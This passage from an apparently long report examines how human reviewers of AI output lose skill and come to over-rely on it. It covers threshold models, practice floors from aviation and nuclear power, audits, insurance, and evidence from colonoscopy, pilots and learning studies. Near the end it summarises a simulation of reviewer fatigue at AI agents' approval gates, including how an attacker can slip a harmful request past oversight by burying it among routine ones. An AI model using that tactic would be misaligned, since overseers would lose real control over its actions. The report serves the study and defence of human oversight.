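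The threshold disappears when the planning horizon is longer than about 23 years, because rebuilding the skill is then worthwhile even from zero. If skill comes back quickly, a much shorter horizon is enough, just over a year at the worked model's learning rate of 0.2 a month. Planning should therefore protect a skill that people regain in months much better than one that takes a decade to build. A company that has already lost its slow-built expertise may have no reason to restore it, even though it would have chosen to keep it.

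### Costs that fall on other people

This assumes that the planner bears the cost of lost skill. Gan and Gan also consider an organisation that bears only 30 per cent of the harm from missed errors. With the intermediate checker, it keeps a capability of 0.57 instead of 2.46 and detects 23 per cent of errors at the first failure instead of 50 per cent.

When reviewers' verdicts train the model, skill is worth more than Gan and Gan's calculation implies. In the simple error balance, a fall in skill from 0.8 to 0.2 makes missed errors twelve times as common, compared with four times if the model's error rate had stayed the same. A company that trained a model only for its own use would suffer those extra errors itself, so it would have a strong reason to pay for practice. But when a developer pools verdicts from thousands of customers, the damage is spread over all of them, so each customer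 has little reason to maintain its reviewers' skill just to protect the model. *The AI Skill Trap* makes this argument about workers, who get the benefits of AI at once while the decline in the quality of training data falls gradually on everyone, and planning over a long life doesn't correct this.

Future reviewers also depend on decisions that someone else makes. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the problem the Missing Junior Loop. In their model, new expertise forms at a rate proportional to

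(education)^γ × (routine work + σ × simulated practice)^(1 − γ)

where the terms in brackets are amounts of time, γ is the weight of theory and σ, from 0 to 1, is how realistic the simulation is. Because the two parts multiply, no amount of education makes up for a complete lack of practice. If γ is one half, cutting juniors' routine work to a quarter halves the inflow of expertise and eventually the stock. Simulation can fill the gap, but at a σ of 0.5 each lost hour of work takes two hours to replace, and someone has to pay for hours that used to pay for themselves. The equation is an assumption, with no estimate of γ or σ for reviewers.

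Catalini and colleagues add that experts who correct AI output create the data used to automate their own work. In the worked model, this corresponds to a higher correction ratio, which lowers the half-checking level at which skill collapses.

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. Juniors become seniors only by doing work that the AI doesn't cover, and that work shrinks as the AI improves. A firm that doesn't deliberately give such work to juniors, and make them answerable for the results, stops producing its own seniors. In the baseline simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032, but the loss reaches 1.5 per cent of its tasks by 2035 and 9 per cent by 2050. The dates depend on an adoption curve that Catrinescu imposed, but the delay matters more because a manager with a three-year horizon would never see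 the loss.

### Practice floors in aviation and nuclear power

Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice instead of leaving the choice to the employer. A licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter, which is about a tenth of full-time hours. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. To fly passengers, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days.

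Gan and Gan propose adapting the reactor rules to review, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. They would set the minimum at the amount needed to secure a required detection rate, since reviewers can put in the hours without learning anything. Existing rules also count time in the role, and a shift spent watching automation may count in full.

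### What each intervention changes

The worked model gives a rough idea of which measures remove the tipping threshold and which only postpone collapse. Its parameters are round numbers, so the comparisons between measures matter more than the exact values.

| Intervention | What it changes | Effect on the threshold | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required practice | Sets a minimum for 1 − *r* | Removes it above about 0.6% of cases | Reviewers' time |
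| Independent audits | Raises *w* | Removes it above about 1.1% of errors | Skilled outside checkers |
| Rotation on a fixed schedule | Sets an average minimum for 1 − *r* | Same as required practice | Slower work by those without AI |
| Planned outages | Sets a minimum for 1 − *r*, in bursts | Removes it if regular, delays collapse if one-off | The whole team slows at once |
| Insurance conditions | Depends on what the insurer checks | None unless the insurer enforces practice | Premiums and inspections |

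Without required practice, the skill of a team at *h* = 0.25, beyond the fold, would fall to zero. If its members must work through a random 1 per cent of cases, skill settles at 0.10 and the model's error rate at 54 per cent. This removes the threshold, but review is still very poor. Requiring 5 per cent gives a skill of 0.23 and an error rate of 33 per cent, and keeping errors within a 20 per cent limit requires working through about 20 per cent of cases. If working through a case takes an hour and accepting an answer takes five minutes, that last requirement adds an average of 11 minutes per case.

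Reviewers need far more practice if they compare themselves with the AI instead of responding to its errors. In the delegation model, a practice floor removes the low-skill outcome only if it raises people's skill above the AI's. With the default numbers and an AI skill of 0.5, that takes practice on two thirds of all tasks. A company would therefore need to know whether its reviewers respond to the AI's skill or its errors before it could set a floor with confidence.

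**Independent audits.** The 1.1 per cent limit applies to the share of errors found, not the share of outputs checked. Auditors who recheck 2 per cent of outputs and catch half of the errors in them find only 1 per cent of all errors, just under the limit. Keeping reviewers skilled through audits also takes a lot of checking. For the team at *h* = 0.25 to meet the 20 per cent limit, audits would have to reveal about 62 per cent of errors, or 30 per cent if training also used the results. At 30 per cent, the reviewers' skill would be only 0.20, so the auditors would be doing most of the error detection and would need to keep up their own skill.

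If a fifth of the team always works without AI and everyone else accepts whatever it produces, average skill in the worked model is 0.20. If the whole team takes turns, with each person spending a fifth of the time without AI, average skill is 0.33, because people in the model learn twice as fast as they forget. Rotation also means that a few departures can't take most of the skill with them. The schedule has to be fixed, because in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* people who switch often by choice are more easily locked into AI use. Moving reviewers between teams that all rely on AI gives them no practice.

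Switching off the assistant for one planned week in twenty has about the same effect as a 5 per cent practice floor, because skill barely changes within a week. An outage can also show how the team copes alone, which scattered practice cases can't. A single outage is much less useful. If the team at *h* = 0.25 has already slipped to a skill of 0.10, a month without AI raises its skill to about 0.26, but within three years its skill is back at 0.10 and still falling.

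Insurance can make professionals pay to maintain skills they would otherwise neglect, or it can protect them from the consequences of neglect. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models professionals who promise to pay damages if they miss an AI failure. The promise is cheaper for those who have kept their skill, so clients can use it to identify them. An insurer's money can back larger promises, but unless the insurer inspects the professionals' practice, it doesn't widen the range of contracts over which a given promise distinguishes skilled professionals from unskilled ones.

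Insurance also weakens the incentive to preserve skill, partly because insurers add a margin to the premium and partly because skilled providers who pay the average premium subsidise less skilled ones. Inspection removes the subsidy but not the margin. In Bauer's model the provider neither learns from nor trains the AI, so the results don't apply directly to the threshold. For a review team, an insurer that checks training logs and requires unaided work would in effect enforce a practice floor. An insurer that only pays claims would leave the team with less reason to practise than it had without insurance.

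## Evidence on how fast skill decays and reliance grows

Whether a review team needs required practice, and how much, depends on three numbers whose values were assumed in the worked model: the decay rate β, the practice rate α and the half-checking level *h*. Most of the evidence on β comes from doctors and pilots. The evidence on α comes mainly from students and online volunteers, who were learning something new. There is almost no direct evidence on *h*.

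### Endoscopists working without their AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for small growths, some of which, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The usual measure of the doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures that find at least one. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared this rate in procedures done without AI, before and after several Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The 19 experienced endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before the AI arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this study among others.

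The detection rate, like the count of caught errors, falls if doctors miss more or if fewer patients have something to find. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), summarising published criticism in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument. Two secondary measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which Margondai and colleagues find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

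Patient mix probably explains part of the fall in Poland. In a Norwegian trial, the odds of finding a polyp rose by about 17 per cent for every five years of a patient's age. If the same held in Poland, age alone would explain the whole fall only if the later patients were about ten years younger than the earlier ones.

That trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), is also the closest thing to a replication. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before they had the AI, while they used it, and after they lost access. It measured the share of procedures that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six doctors with more than 1,000 earlier procedures, the share was 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent in the three phases. For the seven with less experience, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per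 cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's last phase differed significantly from its first. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same.

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times the odds in the first, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish fall corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside that interval. The Norwegian data are therefore evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but much weaker evidence against a temporary loss. The Polish doctors did some procedures with the AI and others without it over the same period, so their skill was measured while they were still using it. The Norwegian doctors did their last set of procedures without AI, and each one was practice that could restore lost skill.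 With the worked model's α of 0.2 a month, half of the lost skill would return in three and a half months. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone.

The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the AI. It did not raise their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have been averse to it. A doctor who ignores an assistant gets as much practice as before. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill in that group.

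Even if unaided detection did fall in Poland, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less hard. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the AI was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI's marker could carry that habit into procedures without it. Gan and Gan also point out that the Polish study's design cannot separate lost skill from changed effort. The study may therefore have measured reliance, which can change in a day, rather than skill, which takes longer to change.

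By contrast, Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection held up for three years after the AI's introduction. Pedersen and colleagues warn, however, that doctors' skill can change over three years for other reasons, which could hide an effect of the AI. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent, and Sánchez concludes that it doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

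Colonoscopy also offers a rough idea of α. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research estimating that trainees need 325 procedures to reach adequate detection in male patients and 539 in female patients. At 30 procedures a month, that would take about 11 and 18 months respectively. If skill builds with the number of cases rather than with time, α depends on how many cases a reviewer sees in a month, and a programmer who reviews dozens of changes a day could learn much faster than an endoscopist.

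### Pilots and the older research on retention

Pilots have long worked with capable automation. Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator in 2014. According to Gan and Gan's summary, those who relied on cockpit automation retained their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. The thinking skills that suffered are the parts of flying most like review. Margondai and colleagues list them as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

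Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. An earlier simulator study by Ebbatson and colleagues also linked manual handling to recent flying. If this carries over to review, recent practice protects a reviewer's skill more than a long career does. That would fit the worked model, in which practice and disuse change current skill and seniority has no effect.

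But nobody assigned those pilots to fly more or less by hand. Pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do so more often, and that alone would produce the correlation. The test also measured manual flying, the skill that Casner and colleagues found to last best.

Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled earlier studies of people who had stopped using a skill. Skills faded with disuse, and faster on cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than on physical ones. Finding faults in someone else's work is a cognitive task that demands accuracy, so reviewers' skills probably fade relatively fast. But people in such studies had no practice at all, whereas a reviewer who relies on an assistant still reads its output and sometimes catches a mistake. The decay in those studies is therefore closer to an upper bound on what reviewers lose.

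### Skill that people never acquired

Experiments with current AI models mostly concern people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025) had high school students practise mathematics with GPT-4. After four 90-minute sessions, students who could ask it for anything scored 17 per cent lower on an exam without AI than students in the control group. The students were still acquiring the skill, so the result doesn't show that AI eroded it, although the study is often described that way. Suppose the control group's skill rose from 0.50 to 0.60 while the AI group's stayed at 0.50. The AI group would then score 17 per cent lower without having forgotten anything. The experiment is evidence that assisted practice builds less skill, which concerns the α term in the models, not the β term.

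Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar experiment with people learning an unfamiliar programming library. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this experiment AI help could weaken conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, while people who stayed mentally engaged with the AI still learned. Of the learning experiments, this is the closest to the review loop, because reading and debugging code are the skills a software reviewer needs most. It too concerns skill that did not form, and Gan and Gan decline to treat it as an estimate of long-term deterioration.

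Wu, Belem and colleagues tested this with logic puzzles. Participants had to put six objects in order from five clues, first alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without AI help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object and deducted either 0.10 or 0.18 points, where a solved puzzle earned one point. Of 150 people, 124 remained after exclusions.

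All three groups got faster. The group without AI improved by 1.95 correct objects a minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66 and the group with cheap help by 1.32. The difference between cheap help and none was significant only in a one-sided test at the 10 per cent level. At the end, accuracy was the same in all three groups, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for the group without AI. The experiment therefore shows no loss of skill and, at most, a smaller gain.

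The number of requests for help did not predict how much a person improved. The share of time people spent thinking before they asked did, but the interval for the effect barely excluded zero, which would mean no link (0.002 to 0.246). The study did not assign people to think longer, so motivation could explain both the thinking and the improvement. Still, the definition of reliance used here counts whether a person works a case through, and the puzzle data suggest this is the right thing to count. Tracking only how often a reviewer opens the assistant would miss it.

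Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people. Participants solved problems for ten to fifteen minutes, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

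| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI (%) | Solved alone, control (%) | Skipped, after AI (%) | Skipped, control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57 | 74 | 20 | 11 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

The first row overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and the AI helped weak participants pass that test. This removed 26 per cent of the control group but 3 per cent of the AI group. The second experiment screened people with a test before the AI appeared. The effect shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was not significant.

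Ten minutes with a chatbot is very unlikely to have erased an adult's knowledge of fractions. Some of the shortfall comes from people giving up, since in each experiment the rise in skipped problems is about half the size of the fall in solved ones. The rest may come from missed practice, because the control group worked through the earlier problems and saw the right answer after every mistake. In the second experiment, people who used the AI mainly for direct answers scored 11 points lower on the last test than on the first. This drop is weak evidence of forgetting, because the first test had one-step problems and the last had three-step ones, so a person with unchanged skill who had not practised in between would also have scored lower.

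A person who gives up after a few minutes of easy answers will accept the next output without working it through, so giving up increases reliance at once, before any skill has faded. Liu and colleagues don't know how long the effect lasts, because they tested people right away, but they cite a trial by Barcaui that found lasting deficits among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework. Participants in Liu's study also lost nothing by skipping, whereas a professional reviewer who approves a faulty change may be held responsible for it.

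### Calculators, tutors and other contrary evidence

Earlier tools did not have the effects that the models predict. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 studies, in which using calculators in class improved pupils' arithmetic and problem-solving. They also cite a synthesis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment.

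The second result has little bearing on review. It concerns general mental decline, and people in decline probably give up on new devices, which would produce the same association. The calculator result is harder to dismiss. One possible explanation is that calculators do the arithmetic but leave the pupil to work out what to calculate, while a generative model can do both. Margondai and colleagues consider this plausible but call it a hypothesis with early and limited support. Another explanation comes from the delegation model, which has no tipping threshold when somebody else fixes the level of reliance. A teacher usually decides when pupils use calculators. On that reading, the calculator studies show that AI help is compatible with skill when someone other than the user controls how much of it there is. This supports setting practice floors, but it gives no reassurance to a team without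 one.

AI help can also preserve learning. In Bastani and colleagues' third group, the assistant gave hints and withheld answers. *The enrichment paradox* describes the harm as eliminated in this group, while Liu and colleagues describe it as partly reduced. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they had used the AI for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent of the final problems, close to the control group's 77 per cent, while those who had asked for answers solved 65 per cent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who sought hints may have been more motivated to begin with, although the groups did not differ significantly on the first test.

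In the delegation model, the low-skill outcome disappears if accepting an answer gives at least about two thirds as much practice as working a case unaided. Hints may come close to that, but ready-made answers, including complete drafts that an AI submits for approval, evidently don't.

Reducing the human role can also go well in breast screening. In the MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes, Swedish clinics randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading of their X-rays or to reading with AI support. Reading with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and took 44 per cent less reading work. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. These results are for radiologists and AI together, so they don't show how well the radiologists would read alone after several years with 44 per cent less practice.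 An estimate of β would help predict that.

### Four decay rates from four data points

*The enrichment paradox* derives a value of β for each of four fields from some of these findings. The last column converts these values to show how much the rates differ.

| Field | Observation | Published β | Half of skill gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Exam scores 17% lower after 4 sessions | 0.047 a session | 15 sessions |
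| Colonoscopy | Detection 21% lower after 12 weeks | 0.02 a week | 8 months |
| Satellite navigation | Correlation of −0.68 over 3 years | 0.01 a month | 6 years |
| Flying | 38% of pilots failed a task after about 20 years | 0.002 a month | 29 years |

All four rates match a single formula:

β = −ln(1 − loss) / time

For colonoscopy, −ln(0.79)/12 gives a decay rate β of 0.02 per week. The formula follows from the paper's skill equation if people hand over every task and get no practice. That can't be true of the endoscopists, because the study measured them in procedures they did without the AI. If they used the AI in half of their procedures and learned nothing from the other half, β would have to be twice as high to produce the same loss, and higher still if they did learn something. The rate would also double if the measured procedures were spread evenly over the 12 weeks, because the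 average one would then have taken place after six weeks of exposure.

Each rate is estimated from one observation, so the fit could not have failed. The researchers concede that it has "zero degrees of freedom". They think the exercise is valuable because one model is consistent with data from four fields and very different timescales. But any decay equation with one adjustable rate will pass through any single point, so a model with the wrong shape would have shown the same consistency. A second measurement of the same people, for example after six months, could have contradicted the model.

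The conversions from data to loss are weaker than the formula. The school figure treats a smaller gain as a loss, as explained above. The navigation figure is based on a correlation of −0.68, in which people who used satellite navigation more over three years had a steeper decline in spatial memory. The correlation would be the same if every participant's decline had been ten times smaller, so it cannot yield a 30 per cent loss without a separate measurement of how much memory declined. The paper gives no such measurement and only calls the correlation and the loss "consistent".

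For pilots, the paper treats a 38 per cent failure rate as a 38 per cent loss of capability, on the grounds that nearly all of them had once mastered the task. This is reasonable if capability means the probability of passing that particular test, but it can be far off if capability means the underlying skill and the test has a pass mark. Suppose pilots' skill has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and passing takes 0.80. About 2 per cent fail. If the mean falls to 0.815, about 38 per cent fail, although the average pilot has lost only 9 per cent of the skill. The decay rate would then be a fifth of the published one. The paper also assumes about 240 months of exposure, but nobody tested these pilots at the start of that period.

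The paper gives four rates that span a factor of about 25, from 0.002 to 0.047, and attributes this to real differences between skills. But the 0.002, for flying, is per month, and the 0.047, for the school sessions, is per session. The colonoscopy rate of 0.02 a week is about 0.087 a month, 43 times the rate for flying. If the school sessions were a week apart, the school rate would be about 100 times the flying rate. The worked model has a threshold at some rates in this range but not at others. With α at 0.2 a month and a correction ratio of 9, the fold is at *h* = 0.24 for the colonoscopy rate. For the flying rate it would be at 1.58, which *h* can never reach, so a team whose skill faded that slowly could not tip.

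*The enrichment paradox* also uses a larger dataset of 102 mathematics scores from the international PISA tests, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The researchers used each country's internet adoption as its level of reliance and estimated a practice rate of 0.013 and a decay rate of 0.004. They report that their model explains 94.6 per cent of the variation with three parameters. Separate straight lines for each country explain 98.1 per cent but use 30 parameters. On BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters and for which lower is better, their model scores 521, the straight lines 541 and a simple exponential decay 547.

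The model's ranking depends on which parameters are counted. An equation for change needs a starting value for each country, but the model's count of three parameters leaves out these 15 values, which are presumably the first test scores. The exponential model's count includes its 15 starting values. Counting them for both would raise the three-parameter model's comparison score by about 69, to 590, and put it last. Much of the explained variation must also come from the fact that countries with high test scores in 2003 still had fairly high scores later. Internet adoption is a very loose proxy for handing mathematics to a machine. The average test score across OECD member countries fell by 5.6 per cent over the two decades, less than the model predicted. The researchers count this as support too, because calculator-like tools are in the model's safe region, so it is hard to see what result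 they would have counted against the model.

They also cite Bastani and colleagues' hint group as preliminary support for two basins, since students who kept some practice did well and those who delegated did not. But the two groups had different assistants from the first session. Evidence for two basins would have to show that people can reach different outcomes under the same conditions.

Of the four rates, only the colonoscopy figure comes from professionals whose unaided detection was measured before and after. That figure is contested. Taken at face value, it is close to the worked model's β of 0.1 a month, but the agreement is a coincidence of round numbers and doesn't validate either one.

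### Why people check less

None of these studies measures how the share of cases people work through changes with the number of errors they find, which is what *h* summarises. The available evidence concerns other reasons for relying on AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, asked 401 people to predict how long 24 simple tasks would take alone and with help, which some imagined coming from an AI and the rest from another person. Another 836 people did the tasks alone or with AI. People expected the AI to save more than a minute, but on average it saved no time. Work with the AI took almost a minute longer than predicted, while the predictions for unaided work were accurate. The AI made the work feel easier, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

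How often people already used AI was unrelated to the size of their mistake, so experience may not correct it. In the worked model, reliance responds only to caught errors. If the work also feels easier with the AI, reviewers will be more inclined to accept its answers however many errors are caught, which has much the same effect as a higher *h*. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this tendency could strengthen itself because people who are used to answers in seconds find working alone slower than it used to feel, and so are more tempted to ask the AI again.

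Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52 per cent (11 of 21) in the first round to 96 per cent (22 of 23) in the third, though the three rounds did not have the same members. There was no comparison group, and many people began using AI more in those months anyway. On the hardest of the survey's four mathematical problems, 48 per cent of answers were right, but participants' confidence in their answers was about 35 points higher. They were less sure that they could prove an answer correct than that it was correct. Daily use is a poor measure of reliance, since a person can use an assistant all day and check everything, but these participants might not check everything, perhaps because checking was the part they felt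 least able to do.

Instruction may not do much to reduce overreliance on AI. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong AI advice misled physicians even though they had trained in AI literacy, and Gan and Gan cite a review that found the same tendency among experts despite training. If reviewers respond in the same way, a company can't lower *h* just by telling them to stay alert.

When errors become rare, reviewers may also miss a larger share of those that remain, even if they still look at every output. The knapsack experiment and the AI verifiers that accepted more wrong answers from stronger models are both consistent with this, but the remaining mistakes there were probably harder as well as rarer, so neither isolates the effect of rarity. The model treats skill as independent of the error rate. If rarity alone lowers detection, however, *s* falls as soon as *e* does, and caught errors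 fall faster than either.

Reviewers can also have too much to check. An AI agent that runs commands on a computer often has an approval gate, which pauses risky actions until a person agrees. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer at such a gate who tires as requests pile up. After *n* requests, the chance that the reviewer judges the next one properly is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

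where *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests and has sunk to the minimum of 0.2 by the 65th. Turan ran this against 125 actions that he had labelled by hand as safe or dangerous to varying degrees. When the gate sent 64 per cent of them to the reviewer, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent all of them, 57 per cent did. An attacker can exploit this by burying one harmful request among routine ones. With 50 routine actions as cover, the attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time at a gate that escalated most routine actions, and never at a gate that escalated a quarter of them.

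Turan acknowledges that the curve is an assumption, and no humans took part. Even the three "reviewers" who disagreed about which actions were risky were AI models playing different characters. Any curve that falls fast enough with workload will make full escalation worse than partial escalation, so the simulation shows that the effect is possible but not where it begins for real people.

Fatigue could also undermine a practice floor. If the required cases are added to a full day's approvals, a tired reviewer will click through them and get no practice. A floor of 20 per cent therefore has to replace some of the reviewer's other work, or much of the practice will be logged but not done.

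## What data could locate the thresholds

Suppose a company tests its reviewers with planted errors, audits a sample of the model's outputs against an answer key, and finds a steady reviewer skill of 0.642 and a true error rate of 14.75 per cent. In the worked model, these two numbers show how far the team is from the fold. They don't show how soon the team could collapse, or even whether there is a fold.

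### What a single snapshot settles

The steady-state formulas turn the two measurements into the model's two combined parameters:

g = (1/e − 1) / s = 9

L = s(1 − s)e² = 0.005

With a correction ratio of 9, the fold is at *L* = 0.025, so this team's *L* is a fifth of the fold value. *L* grows with the square of the half-checking level *h*, so *h* would have to rise by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, before skill collapsed. The company can work out this factor without knowing *h*.

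Sampling error has a limited effect on this estimate. If the company plants 100 errors and audits 200 outputs, the 95 per cent interval for *g* is about 6 to 14, but *L* is still only 13 to 30 per cent of its fold value.

The snapshot contains no information about time. If α, β, *u* and *k* were all ten times smaller, the steady state would be the same and any collapse would take ten times as long. Logging reliance helps a little. If reviewers work through 47 per cent of cases, *h* must be 0.10 and β must be half of α. The rates themselves are still unknown, and they affect where the threshold is. If only *u* and *k* are three times smaller than in the worked example, the skilled state becomes unstable at *h* = 0.194, before the fold at 0.224. If they are ten times smaller, it becomes unstable at 0.153.

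A parameter is identifiable if data can single out its value. *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* (2023) distinguishes structural identifiability, which is whether continuous, noise-free observations would determine the parameter, from practical identifiability, which is how well finite, noisy data do. The separate rates here are not structurally identifiable, because even a million audits of a team in its steady state would reveal only ratios and combinations such as *L*.

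A larger problem is that the three measurements don't determine the reliance formula. The version without the squares, which has no threshold, fits them equally well with an *h* of 0.106. The data are therefore consistent with a team less than halfway to a collapse and with a team that can't collapse.

### A lesson from school test scores

*The enrichment paradox* ran into the same problem when it fitted its skill equation to the PISA mathematics tests. The fit to the average for OECD countries, which are mostly rich, used seven scores from 2003 to 2022. To check whether these scores determined the practice rate, the researchers used a profile likelihood, which fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time and records how good the best fit is. If the fit is equally good at every value, the other parameters can compensate for any change in the fixed one. *On structural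 and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) recommends this method over the classical approach based on the Fisher information matrix, an approach it considers severely flawed.

The profile for the practice rate was flat from 0.0001 to 0.1 because a suitable decay rate could compensate for any value in that range.

The profile from the 15-country data peaked clearly at a practice rate of 0.013, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.008 to 0.038. Internet adoption in these data ranged from 2 per cent (Indonesia in 2003) to 97 per cent (Sweden), and more data without that variation could not have produced such a clear peak. But the precision depends on using internet adoption as a loose proxy, and on assuming that students everywhere learn and forget at the same rates. If schools in a low-adoption country simply improved, that would wrongly shift the estimate of the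 practice rate.

The interval is also too wide to locate a threshold precisely. With the paper's decay rate of 0.004 and a correction ratio of 9, the worked model's fold would be at *h* = 0.22 for the lowest practice rate in the interval and 0.49 for the highest.

The fit can't test for tipping. It takes internet adoption as given and leaves out the equation for reliance, so it lacks the feedback that could produce two stable states.

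The model comparison has a similar weakness. The paper fits its skill equation, a straight line, an exponential decay and a logistic decay to the seven average scores, each with two parameters, and compares them using AIC, a measure similar to BIC. The skill equation does best, with the logistic curve 1.7 points behind and the other two more than 4 points behind. The logistic curve therefore has about 43 per cent as much support as the skill equation, so the data only weakly favour the skill equation over it. The curves would differ sharply only after a collapse or during a recovery, and the data include neither.

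Other causes of the decline are hard to exclude. The researchers point out that scores were already falling before the pandemic, from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018. But scores fell another 17 points by 2022, so most of the decline came in the interval that included the school closures. The fitted curve also misses the 2018 score by 5.1 points, nearly half of the fall up to that year. The researchers argue that any rival explanation would have to correlate with internet adoption across 15 countries, and they concede that their data can't establish causes.

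Newer results could provide a better test. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46 per cent of students in OECD countries now use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Chatbot use is a much closer measure of delegation than internet access. The same report shows that average mathematics scores in OECD countries fell by 22 points between 2015 and 2025, while the OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports a fall of 8 points in other education systems. But countries inside and outside the OECD differ in many other ways, so a steeper fall in one group wouldn't identify the cause either.

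### Measuring skill without the assistant

Any of these estimates needs a measure of unaided skill, and results achieved with AI are a poor substitute for one. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a game in which players with AI help finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, against 21.5 for players without it. But the better people did with help, the worse they tended to do alone afterwards (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). In the logic-puzzle experiment of Wu, Belem and colleagues, people who used AI placed 0.22 fewer objects correctly per minute once they lost access to it, while those who had never asked for help placed 0.15 more.

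Gan and Gan propose testing reviewers without the checker on a mixture of planted errors and clean cases. The clean cases matter because a reviewer can catch more errors simply by rejecting more work. Their measure comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of errors rejected) − z(share of sound work rejected)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer who rejects 60 per cent of errors and 5 per cent of sound work has a d′ of 1.90. One who rejects 80 per cent of errors and 20 per cent of sound work has a higher *s* but slightly worse judgement, with a d′ of 1.68. A company that tracks *s* should therefore compare reviewers at the same false-alarm rate.

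In Gan and Gan's model, the squares of d′ for independent sources of evidence add up. In their example with the intermediate checker, the square is 2.71 for people alone and 8.96 for people with the checker, so the checker contributes 6.25. The company can also score the checker alone on the same cases. If its square is well above 6.25, either the two sources overlap or people aren't using all the checker's evidence, perhaps because they defer to it. Repeating the checker's test on current work would also reveal whether it has stopped working.

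To estimate how fast skill fades, Gan and Gan would regress each reviewer's score on the previous score and on records of practice and training. The coefficient on the previous score is the share of skill that survives from one test to the next. Random error in the earlier score biases this coefficient towards zero, which would make skill seem to fade faster than it does. They would therefore split each test into halves and use one half to correct for error in the other.

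Single tests are also noisy. With 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases, the standard error in this example is about 0.25 for d′ and about 0.8 for d′², which would fall by only 0.37 in one period without training. Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases, and using 400 of them cuts the standard error of d′ to 0.16. To measure decay, a company would still have to pool many reviewers or wait longer between tests.

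Comparing junior and senior reviewers cannot replace repeated tests. *Knowing What You Know* (2026) studies a deployed system that retrains on its reviewers' corrections and finds that reviewer quality is flat across tenure. The paper concludes that good calibration, meaning confidence that matches accuracy, is a stable trait and not an acquired skill. That may be right, but in the worked model, quality is also flat among reviewers who acquire skill, once practice offsets forgetting. Only changing the amount of practice can separate the two explanations.

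### An experiment for each parameter

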